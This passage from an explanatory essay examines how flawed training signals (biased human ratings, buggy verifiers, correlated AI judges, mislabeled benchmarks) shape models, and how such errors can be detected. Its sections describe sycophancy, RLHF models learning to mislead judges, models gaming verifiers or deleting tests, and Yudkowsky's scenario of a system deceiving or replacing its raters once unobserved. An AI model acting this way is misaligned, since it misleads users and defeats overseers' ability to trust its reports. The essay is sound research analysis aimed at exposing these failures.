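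The correction also requires knowing which of the users' beliefs are false, because a penalty on all agreement would discourage a model from confirming that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. This is easy for questions with an answer key, but the correction doesn't help on questions where developers don't know who is right. Even a perfect version would only stop training from making sycophancy worse, so a base policy that agrees with 30% of users' errors would continue to do so.

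### Do models learn to mislead raters?

Sycophancy depends on a belief that the user already has. Training might also make wrong answers more convincing to people with no opinion, which would be harder for raters to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answer to a question was correct. The questions were about a text, from the QuALITY dataset, or were programming problems, from the APPS dataset. Both datasets include correct answers, so the researchers could count the judges' mistakes.

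In the experiment, training made the models better at convincing people but not at the tasks themselves. On the text questions, judges were wrong 42.9% of the time before training and 58.5% after training with a task-specific reward, which is worse than guessing at random between right and wrong. With a general-purpose reward, the figure rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the text questions and 18.3% on the programs. Judges also became fully confident in more of the wrong answers about texts. When the researchers trained on the true reward instead, the model misled people far less often.

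These results fit Lang and colleagues' account of how raters can reward hidden errors, but they are much weaker evidence than they first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that they say made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they fixed one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

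This doesn't settle the question, since Chandna and colleagues describe their own evidence as partial. They argue that the bugs alone cast doubt on the conclusions. If they are right, the original judges did fall for more wrong answers, but those answers came from models trained on a badly broken reward. We would learn little from this about models trained in the normal way on the choices of paid annotators. The critics add that annotators' feedback differs in important ways from users' feedback, so not finding the effect with one wouldn't rule it out with the other.

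A well-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product seems to involve such a difference. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, because it had become too sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. That explanation fits their theory. It also fits Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that Chatbot Arena's voters strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral claims. The case shows that a sycophantic model can get through a large developer's checks, but it only suggests why, because a company's explanation isn't a controlled experiment.

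### Yudkowsky's argument

The effects so far are modest compared with what some people expect. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, that learning from human ratings would be fatal if it worked perfectly. He says raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learned to predict their ratings accurately would also learn to predict when they give high scores by mistake. A system that maximized the ratings would seek out those cases. With enough power, it could get high ratings by deceiving or replacing the raters.

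He contrasts this with learning facts. If a system believes something false about the world, "reality hits back", because the belief leads to wrong predictions and training corrects it. Nothing similar corrects a goal that fits the ratings but differs from what people wanted. He concludes that as systems become more capable, their abilities will generalize further than their good behavior.

The first half of the argument is well supported. Raters make predictable errors, and a reward model can learn them. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, as $\beta$ grows without limit, the trained policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, including any that score highly by mistake.

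The contrast with facts is less convincing for language models, at least in pretraining, where models are corrected by text rather than directly by the world. Krestnikov's small models generally preferred the truth to an equally common coherent falsehood only when the data included extra steps that checked the results. So training favors the truth only where the data contain enough of its consequences.

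Yudkowsky could reply that a model may learn the truth and still give false answers, as Joshi and colleagues' small model did when it imitated untruthful agents. The evidence supports him on this point, and it suggests that sycophancy comes less from a failure to learn the truth than from how the model selects an answer.

### Are biased ratings just noisy labels?

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue by Zack M. Davis, the optimist Simplicia objects that neural networks can tolerate many wrong labels. A network can learn to recognize handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than the most common wrong one. She asks why biased ratings should cause death rather than "a small performance reduction".

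The result depends mostly on her condition. Suppose the twenty noisy labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, two for each. With the one reliable label added, the correct digit gets three labels out of 21 and every other digit gets two. The correct digit is still the most common label, just as a true birthday can appear more often than any one of hundreds of scattered false ones. But if the noisy labels for the digit 1 were usually 7, the network would learn to call it a 7. Yudkowsky's argument is about systematic errors like these, so the experiment with digits doesn't address it.

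Training against a reward also differs from learning fixed labels because the model produces the answers that raters or a reward model will score. A mistake that affects one answer in a thousand hardly matters in a fixed data set. But if the mistake comes with a high score, training against a reward makes that answer more common, as in the example where the share of such answers grew from 0.3% to 92%.

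Simplicia's broader point survives, however. She doubts that anyone can establish by philosophy alone how a trained network will behave, and the measurements of Shapira and colleagues partly support her. On most of their prompts, more pressure from a reward model made the answers more truthful. Biased ratings made a model better on some questions and worse on others, in a direction the researchers could predict, rather than causing a small loss everywhere or a general collapse.

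### When is a slightly wrong reward harmless?

Eli Tyre raised a similar doubt with the alignment researcher John Wentworth in a 2023 discussion, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. He asked why, if a reward is a little off in a predictable direction, people wouldn't just lose a little value in the places where it is wrong. Wentworth agreed that the loss would be small if the reward were approximately right everywhere, but he thinks ratings are spectacularly wrong in many situations.

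A short calculation supports him. Suppose the score of an answer is never more than $C$ away from its true value. At worst, the highest-scoring answer is scored $C$ too high and the best answer $C$ too low, so the highest-scoring answer is at most $2C$ worse than the best one, under any amount of optimization pressure. This guarantee holds only if the bound applies to every answer the model could produce, which no sample of ratings can establish. It is also useless if $C$ is large compared with what is at stake. If a correction is worth one point more than agreement but agreement scores higher, at least one of the two scores is off by half a point or more. This seems to happen on a good part of the 30% to 40% of prompts with a tilt toward the user's error.

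Tyre pointed out that ordinary approximations can go wrong too. At 20 he decided to maximize the number of pages he read per day, and predictably switched to lighter books, which gave him little of what he wanted. This everyday failure is closer to sycophancy than Wentworth's examples, in which a powerful system locks raters into suits that make them press the thumbs-up button, or fills a database with high ratings.

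The formula for the trained policy shows that staying close to the base policy protects against strange behavior but does little against sycophancy, which is already common in the base policy. Suppose an answer has a probability of one in a billion under the base policy, as an attempt to bribe or threaten a rater might. At $\beta = 2$, its reward must be about 10.4 points higher than that of ordinary answers for its probability to reach one half, which means that raters would have to prefer it by about 32,000 to one. At $\beta = 20$, a lead of about one point is enough. This protection weakens if developers train repeatedly and start each round from the last result. Ten rounds at $\beta = 2$ with the same reward have the same effect as one round at $\beta = 20$.

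### Learning the task or learning the raters

Wentworth stressed that Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens if a system tries hard to maximize ratings, not whether training on ratings would produce such a system. A model might instead learn what the ratings were meant to measure, or habits that usually earn high ratings.

Wentworth expected the model to aim at the rating process, because whenever the ratings and the intended goal differ during training, a system that pursues ratings gets higher ones. Tyre replied that training would strongly penalize attacks on raters, and that a simple motive such as not hurting people might form early, before the system understood how the rating process works. Wentworth answered that a system with an accurate picture of its training could behave well in simulated tests, because real people rate those tests and would penalize bad behavior, but behave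 differently once it could control those people. Tyre found it awkward that his own hopes require the system to generalize far enough to see that all ways of hurting people are bad, but not so far that it treats every rating as evidence about what raters reward.

The experiments on sycophancy can't distinguish a model that has picked up a habit of agreeing with users from one that works out what raters want, because both will give the same answers to most prompts like those in training. More data of the same kind won't help. Researchers would need prompts that the two kinds of model would answer differently, such as one telling the model that its raters will mark down agreement this time.

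People who discussed *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* were still divided. One said that earlier models more often passed a software test by deleting it, and saw the improvement as a sign that developers can steer models toward the real task. Another said that no publicly known method reliably makes a model care about the facts themselves rather than the signals it receives, and that the newest models still tend to pursue the appearance of success. The improvement is encouraging, but it would also be expected if developers had simply started to penalize deleted tests.

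Davis's dialogue describes a program that was trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level. The program learned to run to the right, and kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training levels separated the goal from its usual location, and was enough to fix this. A few well-chosen cases may correct a reward model's preference for agreement in the same way, but someone has to find questions that the raters get wrong and know the right answers.

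## Are automatic checks and AI judges a better guide?

A verifier avoids several of the mistakes that raters make. When a program compares a final answer with a reference, its marks don't depend on tone, length or the user's beliefs, and it applies the same standard however many answers it checks. If the reference is correct, the marks also reflect the truth, even where most raters share a misconception.

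But a verifier checks only what someone built it to check. If it compares only final answers in mathematics, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof. Software tests can't catch bugs in code they don't run. Many questions, such as whether a legal argument is sound, have no short answer to compare, so developers often use another model as the judge, which brings back some of the problems with raters.

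### How much random error can training survive?

Training can succeed even if a verifier makes many random errors. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed the usual training method, which adjusts each attempt's reward by its group's average and standard deviation. They found that one number determines the direction of learning:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the verifier marks right, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it marks right. If $J$ is positive, correct answers receive more reward on average and become more common. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers come to dominate, and if it is zero, training favors neither.

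Suppose that half of a model's attempts are correct. Two verifiers would then reward them as follows:

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers marked right | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong answers marked right | 20% | 60% |
| $J$ | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Average reward | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Adjusted reward for a correct answer | +0.70 | −0.10 |
| Adjusted reward for a wrong answer | −0.70 | +0.10 |

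Both verifiers mark 55% of the answers as correct, so the average reward does not show that Verifier B trains the model in the wrong direction.

Rad and colleagues tested the same error rates on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, by training it on 10,239 Python programming problems and randomly flipping some of the test results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems. After two passes through the data, it solved 20.8% with unaltered results, 18.6% with Verifier A's error rates and 0.16% with Verifier B's. With $J$ at zero, it solved 13.4%, almost the same as before training.

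Their theory also predicts that any positive $J$ eventually leads to the same accuracy, and that a lower $J$ only slows training. The runs were too short to confirm this. With $J$ at 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when all errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives.

The theory can explain that difference, because the speed of learning is proportional to $J$ divided by the standard deviation of the marks. When few attempts are correct and the verifier rejects most of those, nearly every mark is zero. The standard deviation is therefore small, and each rare "right" counts for a lot. At the model's initial accuracy, this makes learning about 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives as with the false positives. (Rad and colleagues instead cite their formulas for late training, but those favor the verifier with false positives.)

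The theory assumes that the model sometimes gets the answer right, since training can't strengthen an answer that never appears. It also assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. The crude program that looked for "Harrisburg" at the end of an answer made mostly systematic errors, which a model can learn to exploit. If all its errors had been random, a model could slowly have learned the capital from it, because its $J$ on the ten marks was 0.2.

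### What systematic errors do

Egashira and colleagues planted random and systematic errors in an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained models, mainly Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They tested each model on 500 new sums after up to 500 training steps. The table shows the share each model solved on the first attempt.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3 | Olmo 3 |
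|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers that are within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

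Systematic false negatives mostly just delayed learning. The models first stopped using the rejected format and then improved normally. They improved even when the verifier rejected every correct answer in English. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, and Olmo 3 learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. But Olmo 3 hadn't caught up by the end of the run in which the verifier rejected half of its correct answers at random, so calling the effect a delay partly assumes that it would catch up with more training. False negatives can also block learning completely if the model can't avoid them, for example if a verifier rejects every answer in one subject.

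Systematic false positives did lasting damage. A verifier that accepted near misses was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50. The model learns from how each attempt's reward differs from the average, so it learns nothing when all attempts at a question earn the same reward. It kept the skill it already had but stopped improving. Some of that skill may have been easy to get, since the untrained Qwen3 solved 53.3% of the sums when the researchers only made its sampling less random.

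"Certainly" also led to a plateau. The model began its answers with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", it wrote computer code followed by an invented result. For the sum above, it gave −33.054, while the correct answer is 79.637.

### Why "python" was worse than "Certainly"

Rad and colleagues' threshold doesn't predict this collapse. The "python" verifier never rejects a correct answer, so its true-positive rate is 100% and $J$ can't fall below zero. But a wrong answer that contains "python" gets the same reward as a correct one, and writing code is probably easier to learn than adding decimals correctly.

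Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two words with a measure they call *conditional advantage*. They mark every attempt with the perfect verifier, adjust the marks as in training, and average the result over the attempts that contain the trigger. If two of four attempts are correct, the correct ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. A trigger that appears only in the correct attempts then has a conditional advantage of +1, and one that appears only in the wrong attempts has −1. The measure shows whether the behavior that accompanies a trigger tends to occur with correct answers, not how much extra reward the trigger earns.

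To test the explanation, they trained Olmo 3 about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The result depended on the phrase's conditional advantage and on how often the model used it before training, as these four examples show:

| Phrase | Used before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
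| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

"To the result" and "add the first" occur naturally in correct calculations, so the model learned them together with the arithmetic and reached a plateau. "Reason step by" came from the instructions in the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" also tended to appear with wrong answers, but it was so rare that it disappeared before the model learned to exploit it.

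The error rate before training therefore doesn't reliably predict the outcome. The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common at the start, but one led to a plateau and the other to a collapse. In another test, the researchers narrowed the near-miss rule to accept only answers that were too high, or only ones that were too low. The narrower rule made fewer errors at first but gave worse results, especially for Olmo 3, probably because it pushed the model's answers in one direction.

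The outcome also depends on the model. A small Qwen model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the "python" rule did not harm it. But the near-miss rule made it collapse at every tolerance except an extremely small one, perhaps because it could already produce nearly correct answers. A 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 behaved like the smaller Olmo 3.

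Using the perfect verifier at one step in ten mostly fixed the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. The models also largely ignored "python" if it earned the false reward only half the time. The experiment used simple sums and errors that the researchers chose, and real verifiers probably have several weaknesses at once. But it shows that a verifier can pass a check of its average accuracy and still ruin a model.

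### How often are real checks wrong?

Audits in 2026 found many errors in the checks that developers use to test models. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, each with tests that check whether a model's fix is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, mostly tests that reject correct solutions.

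In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test, for example, failed any program without a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because the auditors chose problems that a strong model had trouble with. The flawed problems they found make up about 16% of all 500. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that roughly 5% to 10% of the problems are invalid.

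OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but then audited that set too and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and software engineers judged 34.1% broken. Some tests were too weak rather than too strict, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

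The best models nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 27.4% are broken, a model that passed every sound task would score only 72.6%, so at least 7.7 percentage points of the best models' score must come from broken tasks. They could have passed those by satisfying a weak test, guessing an unstated requirement or already knowing the solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

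Checks in mathematics can be wrong as well. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult unpublished problems. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The June changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

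All three are test sets, so the audits don't measure errors in training data. But developers who build training checks from the same kind of material would probably make the same kinds of error. OpenAI explains that programmers write tests to confirm one particular change, not to define what every correct solution must do. Training also needs far more problems than a test set does, so experts are less likely to examine each one.

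Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that the most common flaw is less dangerous than a rarer one. A test that rejects every solution gives all attempts a zero, which wastes effort but teaches the model nothing false. Weak tests are rarer in these audits, but they reward incomplete work, so a model could learn to produce more of it. An overly strict test can also do harm if the model remembers the original fix, because the test then rewards it for recalling that fix rather than for solving the problem.

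### Do AI judges share the mistakes they should catch?

An AI judge can assess an explanation or an essay, which a simple program can't. But a model trained against the judge may learn to exploit its weaknesses. Egashira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others, which found that mathematics verifiers that used a language model marked a fixed set of answers more accurately than rule-based ones. However, they were easier to exploit and gave worse results in training. Other researchers found that a single token can manipulate such a verifier.

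A judge is also unlikely to catch a mistake that it would make itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. In a comparison of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In a comparison of 349 models on harder questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

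Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on over 99% of the questions that both missed.

Some of this agreement could come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong and two accurate models both give the correct answer, the method counts that as a shared mistake, which makes accurate models seem to share more errors than they do. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, to people as well as models, so models could agree more often than chance without similar training.

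Shared errors distort a judge's marks, whatever their cause. For example, a judge might get 80% of questions right and mark other models by whether they agree with it. A weaker model gets 60% right, all of them questions that the judge also gets right. Both miss another 20%, and on those they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, so the judge marks the weaker model as 72% accurate (60% + 12%). A stronger model gets 90% right and misses only half of the questions that the judge misses. With the same rate of shared wrong answers, it is marked as 86% accurate (80% + 6%). The judge therefore finds a gap of 14 points between the two models, when the true gap is 30. All the starting figures in this example are invented except the 60% rate of shared wrong answers.

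Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. Their judges only compared multiple-choice answers, so the distortion might be smaller for a judge that reasons about each answer before marking it.

A panel of different judges can help, but only to the extent that their errors differ. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, so on some questions every model gave the same wrong answer. Those models are old and newer ones would miss fewer questions, but Kim and colleagues' results give little reason to expect their remaining mistakes to be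 more varied.

### What users notice and judges miss

People who use a model's answer sometimes find errors that a judge overlooks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took o3's answers to 500 difficult questions and had another model add one error at a time, producing 2,000 faulty answers. For example, it changed a database command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account. Two models then revised the faulty answers, once without help and once with simulated user feedback that explained how to fix the error.

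Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error 86.3% of the time without feedback and 95.6% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B improved from under half to about four fifths. Less informative feedback also helped. Gemini's rate was 89.7% when it was told only that something was wrong. In 1,000 examples from real conversations, feedback raised the rate from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen.

A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The most informative cases are those where only the revision with feedback had fixed the error. The judge preferred that revision as follows:

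| Revising model | Planted errors | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% | 54% |

So the judge did worst on errors that a fairly capable model couldn't fix alone. Gemini 3 Flash showed the same weakness when it judged Qwen's revisions. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time on questions where it had fixed the error without feedback, but only 72.2% of the time where it had needed feedback.

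Style seems to be part of the reason. Revisions made with feedback changed more of the content, while those made without it more often changed tone or formatting, which the judge tended to reward. When two answers differed in little besides a planted error, the judge preferred the original to the faulty version at least 96.6% of the time. It apparently had more trouble recognizing errors when the answers also differed in other ways, as they normally do in training.

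The figures for real conversations are much less certain than those for planted errors. An AI judge, this time shown the feedback, also decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. Its verdicts agreed well with human annotators' on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but poorly on real conversations (0.24). Some of the real-conversation answers counted as fixed may not have been, in which case the judge that compared the revisions was right to reject them. Human raters might not do better. The researchers had hoped to have people compare the revisions, but this proved too difficult because the answers were so long and specialized.

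Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that feedback contains information that models don't have, so training on other models' answers or judgments couldn't replace it. This is plausible when a user has run the code or knows the subject first-hand, but the researchers only had models revise answers and didn't train any models. The simulated feedback also came from the model that had planted the error, so it had exact information about the mistake. Real users are sometimes mistaken, so a model that learned to accept every correction would be sycophantic in another way.

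## How can a misleading signal be found when answers can be checked?

When someone can look up, measure or calculate the right answers, developers can test a training signal against them. But checking takes time, so developers mostly watch numbers that come from the signal itself. They see whether the loss falls, whether training is stable, and how accurate the model is on held-out data (examples set aside from the same collection). Developers can't use these numbers to detect an error that affects the whole collection.

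### Why training looks normal

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with chest X-rays, accuracy fell to about 40% only on images that broke the link between disease and technique. On new test images that kept the link, the model was right 98.2% of the time, so a developer who had only images of that kind would have seen nothing wrong. (A model that looked at nothing but the technique would have scored close to zero on the images that broke the link, so this one had presumably learned something about hearts too.)

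Zhang and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simple model of training. Let $\theta$ be the number that training adjusts, $L(\theta)$ its true error, $\eta$ the step size, and $b$ a constant bias in the signal. Each step is then

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\left(\nabla L(\theta_t) + b\right)$$

where $\nabla L$ is the slope of the true error. The best value has a slope of zero, but training comes to rest where the slope equals $-b$.

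Suppose the best value is 10, $L(\theta) = (\theta - 10)^2/2$, $\eta = 0.5$ and $b = 2$. Starting from 0, training moves to 4, 6, 7 and 7.5, and settles at 8. Without the bias it would move to 5, 7.5, 8.75 and 9.375, and settle at 10. In both cases every step is half as long as the one before, so an observer can't tell from the progress of training that one run will settle at the wrong value. Zhang and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any bowl-shaped error function, if the steps are small enough. The error functions of real networks are far more complicated, so the proof shows only that stable training toward a wrong answer is possible.

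Their experiments suggest that it also happens in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on school mathematics problems, and raised the final answer by 25% whenever a problem mentioned percentages, ratios or fractions. The training loss fell from 0.237 to 0.007. Accuracy on that type of problem fell from 67% to 6%, while accuracy on other problems fell only from 77% to 70%. If the test answers had contained the same 25% error, learning it would have raised the model's score.

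In another experiment, they altered only the automobiles in a standard set of small photographs, and then tested the model on unaltered photographs of automobiles:

| What they changed in training | Automobiles recognized after 50 passes |
|---|---|
| Half of the labels, at random | 92.7% |
| Half of the labels, to favor the model's own likely mistakes | 23.0% |
| No labels, but a faint marker in the corner of every automobile | 61.9% |

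The random errors did little or no harm. The errors that followed the model's own mistakes were about as common but did far more harm, although the results varied greatly between runs. The marker lowered performance by nearly 30 percentage points even though every label was correct. Counting wrong labels would therefore have been a poor way to rank these three data sets by the harm they did.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated hopping robot. When they subtracted a constant from every reward, the robot's true performance fell by 30% to 42%, but training continued without any visible breakdown. They didn't measure whether training had settled, so this case is weaker evidence that stable training can hide an error.

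### Evidence aimed at the error

More data can correct such an error if the data bear on it. Zhang and colleagues had a program search an invented landscape for the place with the highest value. One good region was broad and easy to find, and a better one was narrow and remote. In 19 runs, the program made 332 observations and still ranked the broad region higher. The researchers then added a few true values and had the program fit its model again. The table shows how many of the 19 rankings this corrected:

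| Values added | From random places | From near the better region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 13 |
| 2 | 0 | 16 |
| 5 | 0 | 19 |
| 10 | 0 | 19 |

When they repeated this with a landscape where the broad region really was better, none of the additions overturned the correct ranking.

Targeted examples also helped with the marked automobiles. Before correction, adding the marker to a photograph of something else changed the model's prediction 33.5% of the time. Further training on 50 examples, about half of them correctly labeled photographs of other objects with the marker, reduced that rate to about 10%. Training on the same photographs without the marker lowered it by only 9 percentage points.

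In both experiments, however, the researchers already knew what was wrong. They had added the marker themselves and had decided beforehand which two regions to compare. They also kept only runs in which the program still had the ranking wrong. Zhang and colleagues say they have no general method for discovering unknown errors, so a developer first has to find out which error to target.

### Breaking a suspected association

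A developer who suspects that a model relies on an irrelevant cue can test this directly by measuring accuracy again on examples where the cue no longer predicts the answer. The right answers are already available, so most of the work is finding or making those examples.

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, applied this test to the standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents, which has 400,000 pages in 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and résumés. The pages come from lawsuits against tobacco companies, and 92% of them carry identification codes. A classifier that received only features of these codes sorted 69% of the pages correctly, compared with about 6% for guessing. When Larson and Leach removed the codes, a leading model's accuracy fell by 11 percentage points. The model evidently used the codes but kept most of its accuracy without them.

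Removing a cue can change an example in other ways, so the test is more convincing with a comparison like Zhang and colleagues' unmarked photographs. To test a language model, a developer can add a user's mistaken opinion to a question and see whether the answer changes.

The test works only for cues that somebody has thought of. Larson and Leach mention earlier researchers who used tools that highlight what a classifier relies on and noticed the codes, but didn't pursue them. Testing the model on data from a different source can also expose a cue that nobody has named. Models that saw only the page images lost 14 to 28 points on documents from elsewhere, while models that read the text lost 3 to 4. But such a drop doesn't identify the cue, and it may only mean that the new documents are harder.

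### Checking a sample against independent answers

A more general method is to draw items at random, establish the right answer for each, and count how often the signal is wrong. The answers have to come from a source that doesn't share the signal's errors. A second group of similar raters isn't enough, because their agreement with the first group is weak evidence that either is right.

Sometimes the check takes little work. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) examines DetectRL, a collection of human and machine text for testing programs that try to tell the two apart. By matching records back to the original documents, the researchers found that 336 of the 1,008 "human" texts in one evaluation set were machine-written, as were 10,847 of the 32,574 in the corresponding training set. Because the share was about one third in both sets, accuracy on the evaluation set did not help reveal the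 problem. A program that correctly recognized those texts as machine-written would have lost points.

Larson and Leach reviewed all 400,000 pages and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. The best reported accuracy on the benchmark is 98.8%. If the test pages have the same error rate as the rest, a model that always chose the right category would match the labels only 89.5% of the time. A model that matches 98.8% of them would have to repeat the wrong label on at least 9.3% of the pages, which is nearly nine tenths of all the wrong labels.

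This may not all be error, for two reasons. The benchmark's creators never defined their categories, so Larson and Leach had to publish their own criteria, and some of the labels they counted as wrong may follow a different idea of what a letter is. About 35% of the test pages also have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data, so a model could have memorized some labels without learning any rule behind them.

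### How many checks are enough?

If a share $p$ of the items is wrong and someone checks $n$ of them at random, the probability of finding no error at all is $(1-p)^n$:

| Share of items affected | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

If an error affects 1% of the items, 100 checks will miss it more than a third of the time. A 95% chance of catching at least one case requires about $3/p$ checks, where $p$ is the share of items affected. A developer who finds no errors in 300 checks can only be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%.

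One wrong label is rarely enough to show that an error is systematic, because it looks the same whether it comes from a careless click or from a rule. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of seeing two or more cases in 100 checks is only 26%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 470 checks.

Checkers also make mistakes. If they recognize only 80% of the errors they see, 100 checks have a 45% chance of missing an error that occurs in 1% of items. If they also wrongly flag 2% of correct items, they will raise, on average, between two and three false alarms for every real error they find.

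A good guess about where the errors are saves most of this work. Xin's mathematics verifier, for example, accepted answers that were off by one only when the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Suppose 2% of the items have answers that large and the verifier is wrong on half of them, so its overall error rate is again 1%. An auditor who checked ten items from that group would miss the problem only about once in a thousand audits.

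### Letting models point to wrong labels

A model can help choose which items to check. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a method called *confident learning* on ten well-known data sets. They start with a model's predicted probabilities for each item, taken from a model that didn't train on that item's label. From these they estimate how often items of each true class carry each wrong label, which also gives the total number of errors to expect. They then rank the items by

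$$\hat p(\text{given label}) - \max_{\text{other labels}} \hat p(\text{other label})$$

and flag that number of items from the bottom of the ranking. If an image labeled "cheetah" gets a probability of 3% for cheetah and 95% for tiger, its margin is −0.92, and it will be among the first that people look at.

Five crowdworkers then judged each flagged item, or each one in a sample when a data set had too many. On average they confirmed 51% of the flagged items as errors, which put the error rate of the ten data sets at 3.3% or more. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the method flagged 5,440 of 50,000 images and the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or about 6% of the 50,000.

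But the method missed most of the faulty labels. When experts examined a sample of ImageNet images that it had not flagged, they found fault with 16% of the labels, against 41% for flagged images. Northcutt and colleagues therefore estimate that closer to 20% of the labels are faulty, which means the method found less than a third of them. More than half of the faults in unflagged images were milder, in that the given label was right but another label was too.

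The experts spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with 5 for crowdworkers. At the experts' pace, one person would need about 930 hours to check all 50,000 images, but under six hours to check a random sample of 300. The random sample is the better way to estimate how many errors there are, while flagging is better for finding many of them to repair.

Confident learning depends on the model predicting something different from the label, so it works badly on errors that the model has learned. With a model that repeats nearly nine tenths of the wrong labels on scanned documents, it could flag only a few of them. Confident learning also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class. The mistaken belief that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania would break this assumption, because people make that mistake for a reason that doesn't apply to South Carolina.

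Northcutt and colleagues also compared 34 models on the ImageNet images whose wrong labels people had corrected. NASNet agreed best with the old, wrong labels but came 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small model, went from last place to first. The researchers suggest that larger models learn the labelers' systematic errors more fully. The selection of images probably explains part of the reversal, because a model closely related to ResNet-18 had proposed the corrected labels.

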